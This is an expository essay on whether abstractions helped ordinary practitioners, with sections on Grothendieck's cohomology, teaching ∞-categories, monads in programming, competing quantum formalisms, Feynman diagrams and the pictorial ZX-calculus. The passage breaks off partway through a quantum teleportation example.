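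The best evidence that Grothendieck's 102 pages simplified something comes from later textbooks. According to McLarty, his framework became the standard setting for cohomology. Serge Lang's *Algebra* once listed the axioms and then gave students the exercise of proving all the theorems in any book on the subject without looking at the proofs. Other textbooks pass on the benefit without the full theory. David Eisenbud's *Commutative Algebra*, for example, never defines Grothendieck's categories, but most of the relevant proofs would work in them. Specialists were therefore probably not the only ones to benefit. Mathematicians who need cohomology only as a tool probably did too, though decades later and through other people's textbooks.

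The treatise was about schemes, which let mathematicians do geometry with any system of numbers or functions that can be added, subtracted and multiplied in the usual way. Serre had thought that such systems ought to meet some extra conditions. Dropping those conditions simplified the definition but allowed stranger objects. For example, two schemes have a product that satisfies the definition given above, but its points need not be pairs of points, and it can be empty even when neither scheme is. Grothendieck and Dieudonné warned readers that they would have some trouble getting used to the new language, as they had themselves. They added that knowing the older geometry could make this harder.

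Deligne completed the proof of Weil's conjectures in the early 1970s, using the cohomology that Grothendieck and his colleagues had built. That general theory had reduced the problem a long way, but the last step was still hard. Grothendieck had hoped it would follow easily from general theorems he had proposed, which McLarty noted in 2003 were still unproved. Deligne instead found what McLarty calls an "elegant but difficult geometric argument". In a 1986 letter to Grothendieck, quoted in *the generalist* (2014), Serre wondered whether Grothendieck had given up mathematics only because he was tired of carrying "so many thousands of pages", or whether his approach suited number theory less well.

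Steenrod called category theory "abstract nonsense", which Marquis says people wrongly take for mockery. Steenrod had struggled for some time to find axioms for homology, a close relative of cohomology, and the new language let him do it quickly. *affectionate jokes, reply to Simpson* also treats the phrase as a joke among people who like the subject. But Paul Taylor's textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* lists it with "empty-set theory" among mathematicians' derisive names for a subject whose definitions can look trivial. Both reactions are reasonable. Steenrod had years of examples, but a definition that covers everything usually looks empty to someone who has only one.

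### Could undergraduates learn ∞-categories?

The pattern has since repeated with ∞-category theory, a generalization of category theory that researchers in several areas of geometry and mathematical physics now use but that non-experts find hard to learn. The category theorist Emily Riehl discusses it in *Could ∞-category theory be taught to undergraduates?* (2023).

Her starting example is paths in a space. To combine two paths, you walk each at double speed, so the whole trip still takes one unit of time. Suppose you combine p with q, and then the result with r. You spend a quarter of the time on p, a quarter on q and half on r. If you combine q with r first, you spend half the time on p and a quarter on each of the others. The route is the same but the timing differs, which breaks the rule that grouping makes no difference. But you can smoothly change one timing into the other. When you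 combine these changes, grouping matters again, and a further change connects the results, and so on without end. An ∞-category includes all these levels. A published definition of a similar structure with only three levels takes six pages.

Riehl thinks the fundamental obstacle is that mathematicians build their definitions out of sets. An ordinary category has a set (or at least a collection) of objects and a function that combines arrows. An ∞-category has no well-defined set of objects, and combining its arrows is not a function in the usual sense. Researchers therefore represent ∞-categories by more complicated structures built from sets, and Riehl lists six competing versions. Lecturers often put off defining ∞-categories, and authors sometimes prove results in one version that others had already proved in another.

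She considers two remedies. One is to reason only about how ∞-categories relate to each other, without choosing a version. Many basic definitions and proofs from ordinary category theory then carry over if you put "∞-" in front of the nouns. But this approach covers only a small part of the subject, and it uses techniques that few undergraduates know. Ordinary category theory is not a standard undergraduate course either.

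The more speculative remedy is to replace sets with "univalent" foundations, which are closely related to homotopy type theory. In this system, a proof that two things are the same behaves like a path between them, and "exactly one" means that any two candidates are connected in an essentially unique way. Every construction then automatically respects sameness. In an extension of this system, the definition of an ∞-category needs only two conditions. The Yoneda lemma, which is behind the earlier claim that objects which receive arrows in the same way are interchangeable, also becomes much easier. Part of its proof for ∞-categories is notoriously hard to construct with set-based foundations but is a single short formula with the new ones.

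Riehl says that the hard work goes into setting up the system and showing that it describes the same ∞-categories as before. Robinson's infinitesimals similarly shifted the hard part to logicians. Specialists have already benefited. Researchers first found a more general Yoneda lemma in the new system and only later proved it in the traditional way. *Formalizing the ∞-Categorical Yoneda Lemma* (2023) followed the same programme with a version that a computer can check. But undergraduates would have to learn unfamiliar foundations before they saved any effort, and Riehl concludes only that she hopes the subject will one day seem less forbidding.

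### Monads

Category theory has also supplied a diagrammatic formalism for quantum theory, but the monad is probably the categorical idea that most ordinary practitioners have met. Petricek (2018) traces how monads entered programming. Eugenio Moggi used them to reason about programs, particularly to prove that two programs do the same thing. Philip Wadler then turned them into a tool for writing programs. They became central to Haskell, a language whose functions are supposed to work like mathematical ones, with no hidden effects such as changing a file.

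In programming, a monad combines a kind of result that is richer than a plain value, such as "a number or nothing", with two operations. *Unit* turns a plain value into that kind of result. *Bind* passes such a result to a function that takes a plain value.

Suppose the function `halve` divides an even number by two and returns nothing for an odd one. To halve 40 three times safely, a programmer could check for failure after every step:

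```
case halve 40 of
  Nothing -> Nothing
  Just a  -> case halve a of
    Nothing -> Nothing
    Just b  -> halve b
```

Haskell writes bind as `>>=`. For this monad, bind stops if it receives nothing and otherwise hands on the number, so the whole program shrinks to one line:

```
halve 40 >>= halve >>= halve
```

The result is 5. Starting from 12, you get 6, then 3, then nothing. Other monads define bind differently; for lists, it applies the function to each item and collects all the results. If `step` returns the two neighbours of a number, `step 5 >>= step` gives 3, 5, 5 and 7. Programmers can also write a general function once and use it with any monad. Three laws make this predictable. They amount to the earlier rules for arrows: unit changes nothing, and grouping makes no difference.

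Few people found monads easy to learn from the definition. A well-known joke is that a monad is "just a monoid in the category of endofunctors", so what's the problem? Petricek notes that some programmers read the joke as a tribute to the idea's elegance and others as a symbol of elitism.

In 2009 Brent Yorgey, who was then starting a PhD, described a different problem, which he called the monad tutorial fallacy. He imagined a programmer called Joe who struggles with monads for a week, suddenly understands them, and decides that monads are like burritos. Joe writes a tutorial to spare others the struggle. But the comparison means something to Joe only because he struggled. If he had thought of burritos on the first day, "it wouldn't have helped" (Yorgey, quoted in *burritos for category theorist*, 2015).

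The burrito analogy was a joke, but some people later took it seriously, so Yorgey explained what was wrong with it in *Monads are not like burritos* (2025). The analogy suggests that a monad always has a value inside that you can unwrap. In Haskell, an instruction to read a line of text from the keyboard belongs to a monad, but it contains no text. Petricek is more sympathetic to metaphors. Drawing on cognitive science, he argues that programmers inevitably think of monads as containers or as computations, and that both pictures are part of what the concept means to them. The two disagree less than it seems, since Yorgey accepts that analogies help when they come with concrete examples and active work. *Why I won't be writing a monad tutorial* similarly advises F# programmers to write a lot of practical code with lists and other specific cases first, and to learn the abstraction last.

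None of them tested this by comparing groups of learners, as Sullivan did with infinitesimals. Yorgey's impression is that monad tutorials have improved considerably since 2009, but he says it is impossible to know whether his post helped.

Haskell programmers certainly use monads. *Which monads Haskell developers use* (Figueroa, Leger and Fukuda, 2020) examined 85,135 packages in the language's main public repository. About 30.8% of them, or roughly 26,000, depended on the standard monad library, and the most popular monad by far was the one for keeping track of changing state. Ecosyste.ms' *hackage.haskell.org "monad" keyword* lists only 1,015 packages that depend on the library. The two sources must count packages differently, perhaps because one includes old versions. Neither figure covers all use of monads, since every Haskell program does its input and output through one. The figures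 also don't measure how many programmers could explain the monad laws.

Languages with far more users adopted the pattern without the theory. Microsoft's C# has a feature for querying data called LINQ, whose syntax resembles the database language SQL. Programmers who combine two sources of data with it use bind without having to know the name. Since 2014, Java has had a version of "a value or nothing" whose bind operation is called `flatMap`. F#, another Microsoft language, uses the pattern for jobs such as downloading a web page without making the rest of the program wait. These programmers get shorter code without having to learn much first, because they learn one useful case at a time.

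F# users mostly give up generality. The language has no built-in way to write code that works for all monads, so they cannot reuse a single function for failures, lists and downloads as Haskell programmers can. F# users seem to miss the monad laws less. Petricek observed that tutorials rarely use the laws they teach, and he found no programming tools built directly on them. Even in Haskell, the Blaze library for writing web pages used the special notation for monads although its pages did not form a monad. The library worked, and a later version changed the structure only so that people could combine it with real monads.

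Petricek also thinks researchers too rarely ask whether a monad is the right tool. In 1995 William Wadge proposed using one to describe Lucid, a language for calculating with endless streams of values. Ten years later Tarmo Uustalu and Varmo Vene instead used a comonad, which is a monad with the arrows reversed. An ordinary programmer with one specific job will often find a function written for that job easier than a monad or a comonad.

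## Which quantum formalisms did working physicists take up, and why?

Quantum theory describes matter and light at the scale of atoms, and physicists can write it in several formalisms that give the same predictions. Someone who prefers one formalism therefore does so either because it takes less effort or because it resembles something they already know. These reasons are easy to confuse, because a familiar formalism feels easy to use.

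### Tables and waves

An atom gives off light only in certain colours. Physicists explained this by supposing that an atom can have only certain energies, and that its light carries away the difference between two of them. They had no consistent theory for calculating these energies until 1925, when the first of two appeared within about six months of each other. Werner Heisenberg began the first, matrix mechanics, that summer and developed it with Max Born and Pascual Jordan. It represents position, momentum and energy as infinite tables of numbers, or matrices. Erwin Schrödinger sent the second, wave mechanics, to a journal in January 1926. It describes an electron as a wave spread out in space.

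A weight bouncing on a spring has a quantum version, which physicists use as a model of a vibrating molecule. In suitable units, its position table X begins like this, with every entry divided by √2:

```
0    1    0    0   ...
1    0    √2   0   ...
0    √2   0    √3  ...
0    0    √3   0   ...
```

The momentum table P is similar except for some signs and factors of i, the square root of −1. The energy is half of P² + X². To multiply two tables, you combine the rows of one with the columns of the other, so the first entry of X² is (0 × 0 + 1 × 1)/2 = 1/2. The first entry of P² is also 1/2, so the lowest energy is (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1/2. The next diagonal entries are 3/2, 5/2 and so on, and everything off the diagonal cancels to zero.

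In wave mechanics the energy is the number E in the equation

−½ψ″ + ½x²ψ = Eψ,

where ψ is the height of the wave at position x and ψ″ is the result of differentiating it twice. Try the bell-shaped wave ψ = e^(−x²/2). Differentiating twice gives (x² − 1)ψ, the terms with x² cancel, and ½ψ is left. So E is 1/2 again.

Both calculations are short only because somebody has already found the right tables and the right wave. To find the wave, a physicist in 1926 could draw on a century of work on similar equations for sound, heat and light, but few physicists had experience with matrices. Heisenberg had not known that his tables were matrices until Born and Jordan recognised them. *Bringing some order III*, a mathematics blog post from the University of Seville, gives the complicated and unfamiliar mathematics as one of two reasons why hardly anyone discusses the matrix formulation today. Wolfgang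 Pauli used that formulation to calculate the energies of hydrogen, but the calculation was intricate, and most physicists who wanted to work on atoms chose waves.

Even Schrödinger had to learn the mathematics for his own equation, as he told the journal's editor before publishing, according to the University of Seville's *Bringing some order*. Nor did everyone find waves more intuitive. MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics* quotes Heisenberg as admitting that his own theory, matrix mechanics, had no "directly intuitive geometrical interpretation", because familiar ideas of space and time do not describe how electrons move. Yet in June 1926 he told Pauli that the more he thought about the physical side of Schrödinger's theory, the more it disgusted him. By then Schrödinger had argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent.

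Physicists later returned to matrices to describe spin, a property of the electron that gives one of only two results along any direction you measure. A table with two rows and two columns describes spin much more naturally than a wave in space does. Part of the difficulty with Heisenberg's tables was that physicists in 1925 hadn't studied matrices. Physics students now learn them in their first year or two, so they would probably find the tables less troubling than professors did then.

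### The group plague

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a ball or the ways of reordering a list. Physicists brought groups into quantum theory because electrons are identical, so exchanging two of them cannot change anything measurable.

Suppose an atom has two electrons, one in state l and one in state m. You can write this as l(1)m(2) or as l(2)m(1), depending on how you number the electrons. The sum of the two expressions stays the same when the electrons trade places, while the difference changes sign. The chance of a jump from the sum to the difference depends on an integral that contains both. Renumbering the electrons reverses the integral's sign, but it can't change the integral's value, so the integral must be zero and the jump never happens. Heisenberg used this kind of argument in 1926 to explain, without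 calculating the integral, why some lines were missing from the spectra of atoms.

Three electrons can be reordered in six ways, and some combinations turn into mixtures of one another instead of staying the same or just changing sign. *Introducing Groups into Quantum Theory*, by Erhard Scholz, shows that Heisenberg relied on an algebra textbook some fifty years old and that his classification already fails for three electrons. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had started out as a chemical engineer, noticed the mistakes and worked out the three-electron case correctly. In the interview *Eugene Wigner* (Hoddeson, Baym and Seitz, 1981), he recalled showing his work to his friend John von Neumann, who referred him to papers by the mathematician Issai Schur. Schur had helped develop the general theory decades earlier. The mathematician Hermann Weyl went further and made groups the basis of a 1928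 book on quantum mechanics.

Many physicists hated the use of group theory. In September 1928 Paul Ehrenfest asked Pauli for help with the "terribly many papers on the group-pest" (*Gruppenpest*). He had not managed to read any of them past the first page. Wigner attributed the word to Schrödinger, but he was speaking more than fifty years later, and Scholz cites Ehrenfest's letter. Ehrenfest nevertheless supported the new methods and encouraged a young mathematician, Bartel van der Waerden, to develop a part that physicists needed. Even Pauli, who was famously quick at mathematics and had attended lectures on algebra, said he could follow Wigner's papers only after learning group theory from Weyl.

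In his autobiography, quoted on the mathematics and physics wiki nLab, the American physicist John Slater called papers that used group theory "incomprehensible to those like me who had not studied group theory". He thought their practical consequences were negligible, but he wrote that everyone felt obliged to learn the subject and that there were no good textbooks.

Slater's paper of 1929 offered a way out. Pauli's exclusion principle, in its general form, requires the complete description of a set of electrons to change sign whenever two of them trade places. Slater included each electron's spin in its state from the start. Then he needed only the combination that changes sign, and could ignore the complicated mixtures. Physicists already knew a way to build it, because a determinant changes sign when you swap two of its rows:

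| a(1) b(1) |
| a(2) b(2) | = a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

If both electrons are in the same state, a equals b and the result is zero, which expresses the rule that two electrons cannot share a state. For ten electrons, you write ten rows. Slater remembered hearing that he had "slain the 'Gruppenpest'", and thought nothing else he did was so universally popular. Chemists still use Slater determinants, including in most calculations with density functional theory, which is based on how densely electrons are spread through a molecule.

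Changing sign under every swap is one of the patterns in Wigner's theory. Slater kept the case his colleagues needed most and dropped the rest, much as C# programmers use bind for database queries without learning about monads.

Born told Weyl in 1930 that he hoped to remove as much group theory as possible from the theory of atoms and molecules. The next year, while writing a review of chemical bonding, he found that he could not prove Weyl's results without group theory. He printed the formulas and rules without the proofs, to spare physicists and chemists the difficult mathematical papers. Chemists largely ignored Weyl's method anyway. They preferred to work with the shapes of electron clouds, which were closer to how they pictured molecules and involved easier mathematics.

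Group theory became standard later, when physicists faced different problems. In the 1940s, Giulio Racah adapted it to the everyday calculations used to analyse complicated spectra. From the 1950s, accelerators produced dozens of new particles, and nobody had a reliable theory of the forces between them. Determinants were no help without a known equation to solve, but physicists could still use symmetry to sort the particles into families and predict the missing member when a family had a gap. Murray Gell-Mann predicted one in 1962, and experimenters found it two years later. By then physicists could also read Wigner's book in English. According to nLab, the symmetry group is now almost the first thing one wants to know about any physical theory.

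Slater may well have been right for 1929. His colleagues wanted the energies of particular atoms, and his determinants let them calculate these with mathematics they already knew. The group theory they rejected did not get much easier over the next thirty years, although textbooks on it appeared. The bigger change was in n, the number of problems for which a physicist needed it.

### Dirac's brackets

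Paul Dirac's bra-ket notation, introduced in 1939, met far less resistance and is now taught in most university courses on quantum mechanics. A state is written as a "ket", |ψ⟩. Placing a "bra", ⟨φ|, in front of it gives a bracket, ⟨φ|ψ⟩, which is a number. Its size squared is the probability that a system prepared in state ψ will be found in state φ when you test for it.

Physicists often calculate such a number by going through a complete set of intermediate states. In the notation of wave mechanics, with u₁, u₂ and so on for those states, the step is

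∫φ\*(x)ψ(x) dx = Σₙ (∫φ\*(x)uₙ(x) dx) (∫uₙ\*(x)ψ(x) dx).

In Dirac's notation it is

⟨φ|ψ⟩ = Σₙ ⟨φ|n⟩⟨n|ψ⟩.

In Dirac's notation, you can expand ⟨a|b⟩ into Σₙ⟨a|n⟩⟨n|b⟩ by opening the bracket and inserting |n⟩⟨n|, summed over a complete set of states. This is as hard to get wrong as the chain rule in Leibniz's notation, dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx. The bracket also covers spin, where there is no position x to integrate over, so the same line works for both waves and matrices. But the notation saves much more effort in rearranging a problem than in finishing it, because anyone who wants a number for a wave still has to do the integrals.

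### Calculating with electrons and light before 1948

Quantum electrodynamics, or QED, is the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. These photons are "virtual", meaning they occur only in the middle of a process and are never detected. The electrons can exchange any number of photons, and a complete calculation has to include every possibility.

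Possibilities with more photon exchanges matter less. Each exchange brings a factor of e², where e is the electron's charge, and in suitable units e² is about 1/137, so exchanging two photons matters roughly a hundred times less than exchanging one. Physicists could therefore keep the first few terms and ignore the rest, a method called perturbation theory.

David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* describes two problems with early calculations in quantum electrodynamics. Beyond the simplest approximation, the answers came out infinite, and the algebra was so long that it was very easy to lose a term or count it twice. In the mid-1930s, one of Heisenberg's students attempted a calculation with terms up to e⁴ and ended up with hundreds of them, some four or five lines long.

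Part of the trouble was that physicists had to write a separate term for each order in which the steps of a process could happen. As Wüthrich (2013) explains in *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*, they pictured a process as a series of jumps between energy levels. When two electrons exchange one photon, either of them may emit it, which made two terms. With four emissions and absorptions, there can be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One of Richard Feynman's diagrams covers all of them, because it records what connects to what and leaves the order open. Leaving out the order is abstraction in the strict sense, and it makes the list of terms much shorter.

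### A factor for every line and vertex

Feynman's drawings have two kinds of line, usually straight for an electron and wavy for a photon. A point where a photon line meets two electron lines is a vertex, and it stands for an electron emitting or absorbing a photon. (The pictures with which some teachers now introduce school students to quantum theory belong to a different formalism.) Kaiser gives the rules in a simplified form:

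| Part of the diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| Virtual electron going from x to y | B(x, y) |
| Virtual photon going from x to y | C(x, y) |
| Vertex | eD |

Here B and C are known functions, and D accounts for spin. You draw every possible diagram for the process, multiply the factors in each one, integrate over all the places where the virtual particles could have appeared and vanished, and add up the results. The total is an amplitude, and its size squared is the probability of the process.

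Take an electron that flies through a magnetic field. In the simplest diagram it meets the field once, at a single vertex, which contributes eD. In the next one the electron emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0, and reabsorbs its photon at point 2. This diagram has three vertices, so it has three factors of eD. It also has one virtual electron line from 1 to 0, another from 0 to 2, and a photon line from 1 to 2. Put together, they give

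e³ ∫ D B(1, 0) D B(0, 2) D C(1, 2).

Nobody has to derive this expression from the theory again. A student can write it down from the drawing in a minute, but doing the integral is harder.

Every two extra vertices multiply a diagram's contribution by e², or about 1/137, so complicated diagrams matter less. There are more of them, but their number grows far too slowly to make up for this. Seven diagrams have four more vertices than the simplest one, and 891 have eight more, but eight extra vertices make a diagram's contribution about 350 million times smaller. Toichiro Kinoshita of Cornell worked through all 891 and got an answer accurate to thirteen decimal places.

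Feynman's diagrams gave him a complete and orderly list of the integrals that needed repair, but the rules did not remove the infinities. Most of the integrals he wrote down from the diagrams for two exchanged photons still came out infinite, and he had to repair them one at a time.

### Confusion at Pocono

Feynman first showed his diagrams to other physicists in the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of 28 theorists at Pocono Manor in Pennsylvania, and the talk went badly. Julian Schwinger of Harvard had already spent most of the day presenting his own method for removing the infinities, which used no diagrams. Feynman's talk came late and was rushed. *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (Kaiser 2020), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, lists the interruptions. Niels Bohr objected that pictures of particles moving through space and time violated the uncertainty principle. Dirac asked whether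 the method was unitary, meaning roughly whether the probabilities would still add up to one. Edward Teller asked what had happened to the exclusion principle. Others asked what the rules were.

Wüthrich thinks the sceptics objected mainly to the theory behind Feynman's diagrams. Feynman had based the theory on an older idea of what a wave function is, while his colleagues had moved on to quantum field theory, in which particles are disturbances of a field. Bohr, Dirac and Teller's questions fit this reading well, since none of them was about how to draw the diagrams.

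It doesn't explain why physicists kept having trouble with Feynman's diagrams afterwards, though. Hans Bethe, a leading expert on QED who worked down the corridor from Feynman at Cornell, repeatedly needed coaching. In December 1948 Robert Marshak, who had been at Pocono, thanked Feynman in print for doing a diagram calculation that his group needed. In early 1950 a graduate student and two young researchers exchanged letters to find out why they had got three different answers to the same problem. Pauli admitted in 1952 that he was not expert enough in "graphs" to check a colleague's details. As late as 1953, when anyone could read the rules in a journal, a Stanford professor thought it worth saying in a letter of recommendation that his student understood the diagrams.

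### Dyson and the postdocs

Freeman Dyson, an Englishman trained as a mathematician, came to Cornell as a graduate student in 1947. He talked with Feynman for months, including on a drive across the country in the summer of 1948, and then went to hear Schwinger lecture in Michigan. By September he was the only person who had discussed both methods at length with their inventors.

Dyson quickly wrote two papers in which he proved that Feynman's method, Schwinger's and a third by the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were equivalent. He derived the diagrams from the quantum field theory that his colleagues accepted, and gave step-by-step instructions for drawing them and translating them into formulas. He also showed how to remove the infinities from QED calculations of any length. The infinities appear only in combinations that act like the electron's mass and charge, so physicists can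 replace those combinations with the measured values. Both papers came out months before Feynman's papers, and for years other physicists cited them more often.

Dyson had good reason to prefer the diagrams. He once did a calculation for Bethe that took him several months and several hundred sheets of paper, and Feynman could get the same answer at a blackboard in half an hour. The comparison is lopsided, since Feynman was a phenomenal calculator using his own invention. It shows how much time the diagrams could save an expert on each calculation, but not how long anyone else would need to become an expert.

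That autumn Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had just expanded its intake of postdocs, who came for a year or two of training after their doctorates. Oppenheimer was sceptical of the diagrams at first. Dyson told him that they were "considerably easier to use, understand, and teach" than the alternatives, and Oppenheimer gave in after Bethe intervened. Dyson and 11 other young theorists shared one office for much of the autumn because a new building was late, and there he taught them the method and organised joint calculations.

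Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used Feynman diagrams to calculate how strongly an electron behaves like a magnet. They got 1.001147 in units where the simplest theory gives exactly 1, and their result agreed very well with the experiments of the day. Eight years later, other physicists found algebraic mistakes that had made the fifth decimal place wrong. Karplus and Kroll could use the diagrams to work out which integrals to do, but they could still make mistakes in doing them.

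The postdocs then left for jobs at other universities and taught their own students. Kaiser went through every article with Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, from 1949 to 1954. More than four fifths came from the Princeton postdocs or people they had trained. Of the physicists using the diagrams for the first time, 37% were graduate students and 45% were postdocs. Nearly all the others had finished their doctorates less than seven years before. Older physicists, as he puts it, did not "re-tool". The diagrams spread without textbooks, the first of which appeared in 1955.

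Kaiser concludes that personal teaching mattered more than anything in print. He gives the example of a student at the University of Pennsylvania who wanted to use the diagrams in his dissertation, but nobody from the Princeton network worked nearby. One of the former postdocs advised him to find another topic or leave graduate school.

Some physicists learned the diagrams without a teacher from Princeton. Eugen Merzbacher (2006), who had trained under Schwinger, recalls in his review of Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* that he and his colleagues in North Carolina taught each other from a set of Dyson's lecture notes. So a text could be enough, at least for a group of people who already had doctorates and could ask one another questions. Merzbacher still agrees with Kaiser that such skills are easier to learn face to face.

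### America, Japan and the Soviet Union

The Cold War provides something closer to a test. From about 1948 to 1954, Soviet physicists could read Western papers but could not talk to the people who wrote them. Soviet journals printed no Feynman diagrams until 1952 and only 12 papers with them in the next two years. One physicist wrote six of the 12. He had spent a full year learning the diagrams from Feynman's and Dyson's papers, on a secret assignment for the hydrogen bomb. When Soviet and American physicists began to meet again in the mid-1950s, the number of Soviet papers with diagrams started to catch up.

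In Japan, Tomonaga's group also began with papers. Hideki Yukawa, who was visiting Princeton, sent news and Dyson's unpublished manuscripts to Tokyo. The group was using the diagrams after some months of careful study, but Tomonaga's students had much less to learn because they had already been working on very similar methods. In 1949 the occupation authorities ordered a huge expansion of the universities, and members of the group took jobs around the country and spread what they knew.

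Kaiser puts quotation marks around "natural experiment" when he describes the Soviet case, and he is right to be cautious. Secrecy probably kept some Soviet calculations out of the journals, and physicists there may have had other priorities. The Japanese case also shows that personal contact with the inventors was not strictly necessary. Still, the three cases fit together reasonably well if what mattered was how hard the method was to learn. The Americans had a good teacher and the Japanese had already worked on a similar method, both of which made learning easier, while the Soviet author had no such help.

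A year of study is a lot, but it could be worth it. If the old method takes three months longer per problem, as Dyson's experience suggests it might, a physicist would make up the year after four problems, but very few physicists had four such problems.

### Diagrams where the rules did not work

Fewer than 20% of the *Physical Review* articles used the diagrams for the long QED calculations that Feynman and Dyson had designed them for. More than half were about the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Experiments at the time put the number that replaces e² for these forces between 7 and 57. With a value of 15, the contribution from each further exchange is about 15 times bigger than the last, instead of 137 times smaller as in QED, so you can't keep the first few terms and ignore the rest. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation that used a Feynman diagram for mesons,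 the particles thought to carry the nuclear force.

Physicists went on drawing Feynman diagrams. Some used them to record which particles went into a collision and which came out. Others compared two diagrams to guess which of two effects would be stronger, even if they could not evaluate either diagram. In Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew tried to build a new theory from the diagrams to replace quantum field theory, but Merzbacher judged that it did not live up to Chew's hopes. One physicist likened nuclear calculations with the diagrams to nineteenth-century skull measuring. In 1973, physicists finally discovered that the strong nuclear force weakens at very short distances, which gave them a sound way to calculate with the diagrams at those distances.

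Habit explains this better than saved effort, because in most cases there was no valid calculation to make easier. In homework, students often had to draw only the right diagrams, without the formulas. The diagrams also looked familiar to physicists. Undergraduates had learned to plot motion with time running up the page and space across it, and experimenters spent the 1950s looking at photographs of real particle tracks.

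The resemblance also misleads people. The lines in a Feynman diagram are not the paths of particles, and most authors warn against reading them that way. According to Kaiser, some early textbooks gave this warning but still drew slanted lines, as if the angle meant a speed. Wüthrich found that the diagrams grew out of Feynman's attempt in 1947 to understand Dirac's equation for the electron "not just in a mathematical way". They did lead physicists to think of particles that travel and meet, rather than jumps between energy levels. But a student can apply the rules for lines and vertices correctly with a wrong idea of what the lines are.

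### Who were "the masses"?

Years later Schwinger remarked that Feynman's diagrams had "brought computation to the masses". He did not mean it kindly, and he called them "pedagogy, not physics". But if he was right that they let many more physicists do the calculations, the diagrams are a good example of an abstraction that made things simpler for ordinary physicists.

Kaiser counted 114 authors who used Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review* in the first six years. They were theoretical physicists with years of university mathematics, and most had learned the diagrams from someone in a chain that led back to Dyson or Feynman. That is far more than the handful of people who could do such calculations in 1947, but very few compared with the 300,000 Americans who begin calculus each year. Graduate students could now attempt work that had defeated Heisenberg's students, which was a real gain,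 but only for specialists in training. Ordinary practitioners took up the diagrams later, when physicists who studied solids adapted them to large numbers of interacting electrons. Today a particle physicist can have a computer draw and evaluate thousands of diagrams in minutes.

Four fifths of the first users were still in training, but this is weak evidence that the diagrams were easy to learn, because students learn what their teachers know. The student in Pennsylvania shows what happened without a teacher who knew the diagrams. Age also affected whether the diagrams were worth learning. They had to save more work for a professor who already knew the old method than for a student, and the professor had fewer years left to use them.

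The best evidence that one method was easier than another comes from people who knew both. Dyson understood Schwinger's approach as well as anyone except Schwinger, and still thought Feynman's diagrams were easier to use and teach. Merzbacher had learned physics from Schwinger and was eager to switch to the diagrams. There is much less evidence of this kind for wave mechanics, because almost everyone who chose it in 1926 had known differential equations for years and matrices for a few months at most.

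## Can school students learn quantum theory from diagrams?

The physicists who learned Feynman's diagrams had already studied university mathematics for years. Quantum Picturalism is a more recent formalism that also uses diagrams, but some of the people who have learned it were 16. They redraw pictures according to fixed rules instead of multiplying matrices.

Bob Coecke, then a physicist in Oxford's computer science department, and his colleagues built this pictorial mathematics out of category theory from about 2004, without schools in mind. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that they wanted a high-level language for quantum computing, comparable to Python for ordinary computers. Coecke told Physics World that other researchers had doubted anything so simple could be useful, so his group used category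 theory "to make it look more difficult than it actually is" and got its papers accepted. That explanation is incomplete, because category theory also supplied the proof that calculating with such pictures is rigorous, though learners turned out not to need category theory.

### Spiders

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Its state is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² is the probability of measuring 0. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, and an operation on them is a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, so the matrix for four qubits has 256 entries.

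The ZX-calculus, the main language of Quantum Picturalism, draws each qubit as a wire. Wires meet at green and red dots called spiders, which can have any number of legs and carry an angle. Every diagram stands for one matrix. If all the incoming legs of a green spider with angle θ are in state |0⟩, all its outgoing legs are too. If the incoming legs are all |1⟩, the outgoing legs are all |1⟩ and the result is multiplied by e^(iθ). If some incoming legs are |0⟩ and others are |1⟩, the result is the zero vector. A red spider follows the same rules with |0⟩ + |1⟩ and |0⟩ − |1⟩ in place of |0⟩ and |1⟩.

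To calculate, you replace part of a diagram with another part that stands for the same matrix. Two rules do much of the work:

- *Fusion.* If a wire joins two spiders of the same colour, they merge and their angles add. For green spiders, the shared wire carries either a 0, which makes every leg 0, or a 1, which makes every leg 1 and multiplies the two factors into e^(i(α + β)).
- *Leg-chopping.* If a green and a red spider share two legs, both legs vanish. A green spider with angle 0 copies a bit, and a red one adds the bits it receives, counting 1 + 1 as 0. A bit added to its own copy always gives 0, so nothing passes between the spiders.

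The two sides of a rule can differ by a constant factor, which users often drop.

The CNOT gate, a common step in quantum programs, flips a second bit if the first is 1. The matrix that leaves two qubits unchanged has four 1s down its diagonal and 0s everywhere else, and swapping its last two rows gives the matrix for CNOT. The diagram for CNOT is a green spider on the first wire joined to a red one on the second. To find out what two CNOTs in a row do, you fuse the two green spiders and then the two red ones. The merged spiders share two legs, which you then chop, leaving two plain wires, so the gates cancel. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the same answer, as expected, since flipping a bit twice does nothing. The pictures are more useful for long programs, where engineers use such rules to remove unnecessary gates.

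Every matrix that acts on qubits has a diagram, and rewriting a diagram never changes its matrix. For some years nobody knew whether the rules were enough to turn any diagram into any other with the same matrix. In 2018 Hadzihasanovic, Ng and Wang proved that the rules of the ZX-calculus are enough, a property called completeness. Eight simple rules suffice, according to *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025). So a student can in principle do any qubit calculation without matrices, whereas a physicist who draws a Feynman diagram still has to do an integral. But the theorem guarantees only that a derivation exists, and it may be long or hard to find.

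### Teleportation in algebra and in wires

Alice has a qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and wants Bob to have a qubit in that state. She doesn't know a and b, and measuring the qubit would disturb it. But she and Bob each hold one qubit of an entangled pair in the state |00⟩ + |11⟩ (leaving out constant factors here and below), and she can send him ordinary messages.

In algebra, the three qubits begin as

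a|000⟩ + a|011⟩ + b|100⟩ + b|111⟩.

Alice applies a CNOT to her two qubits, which flips the second wherever the first is 1:

a|000⟩ + a|011⟩ + b|110⟩ + b|101⟩.

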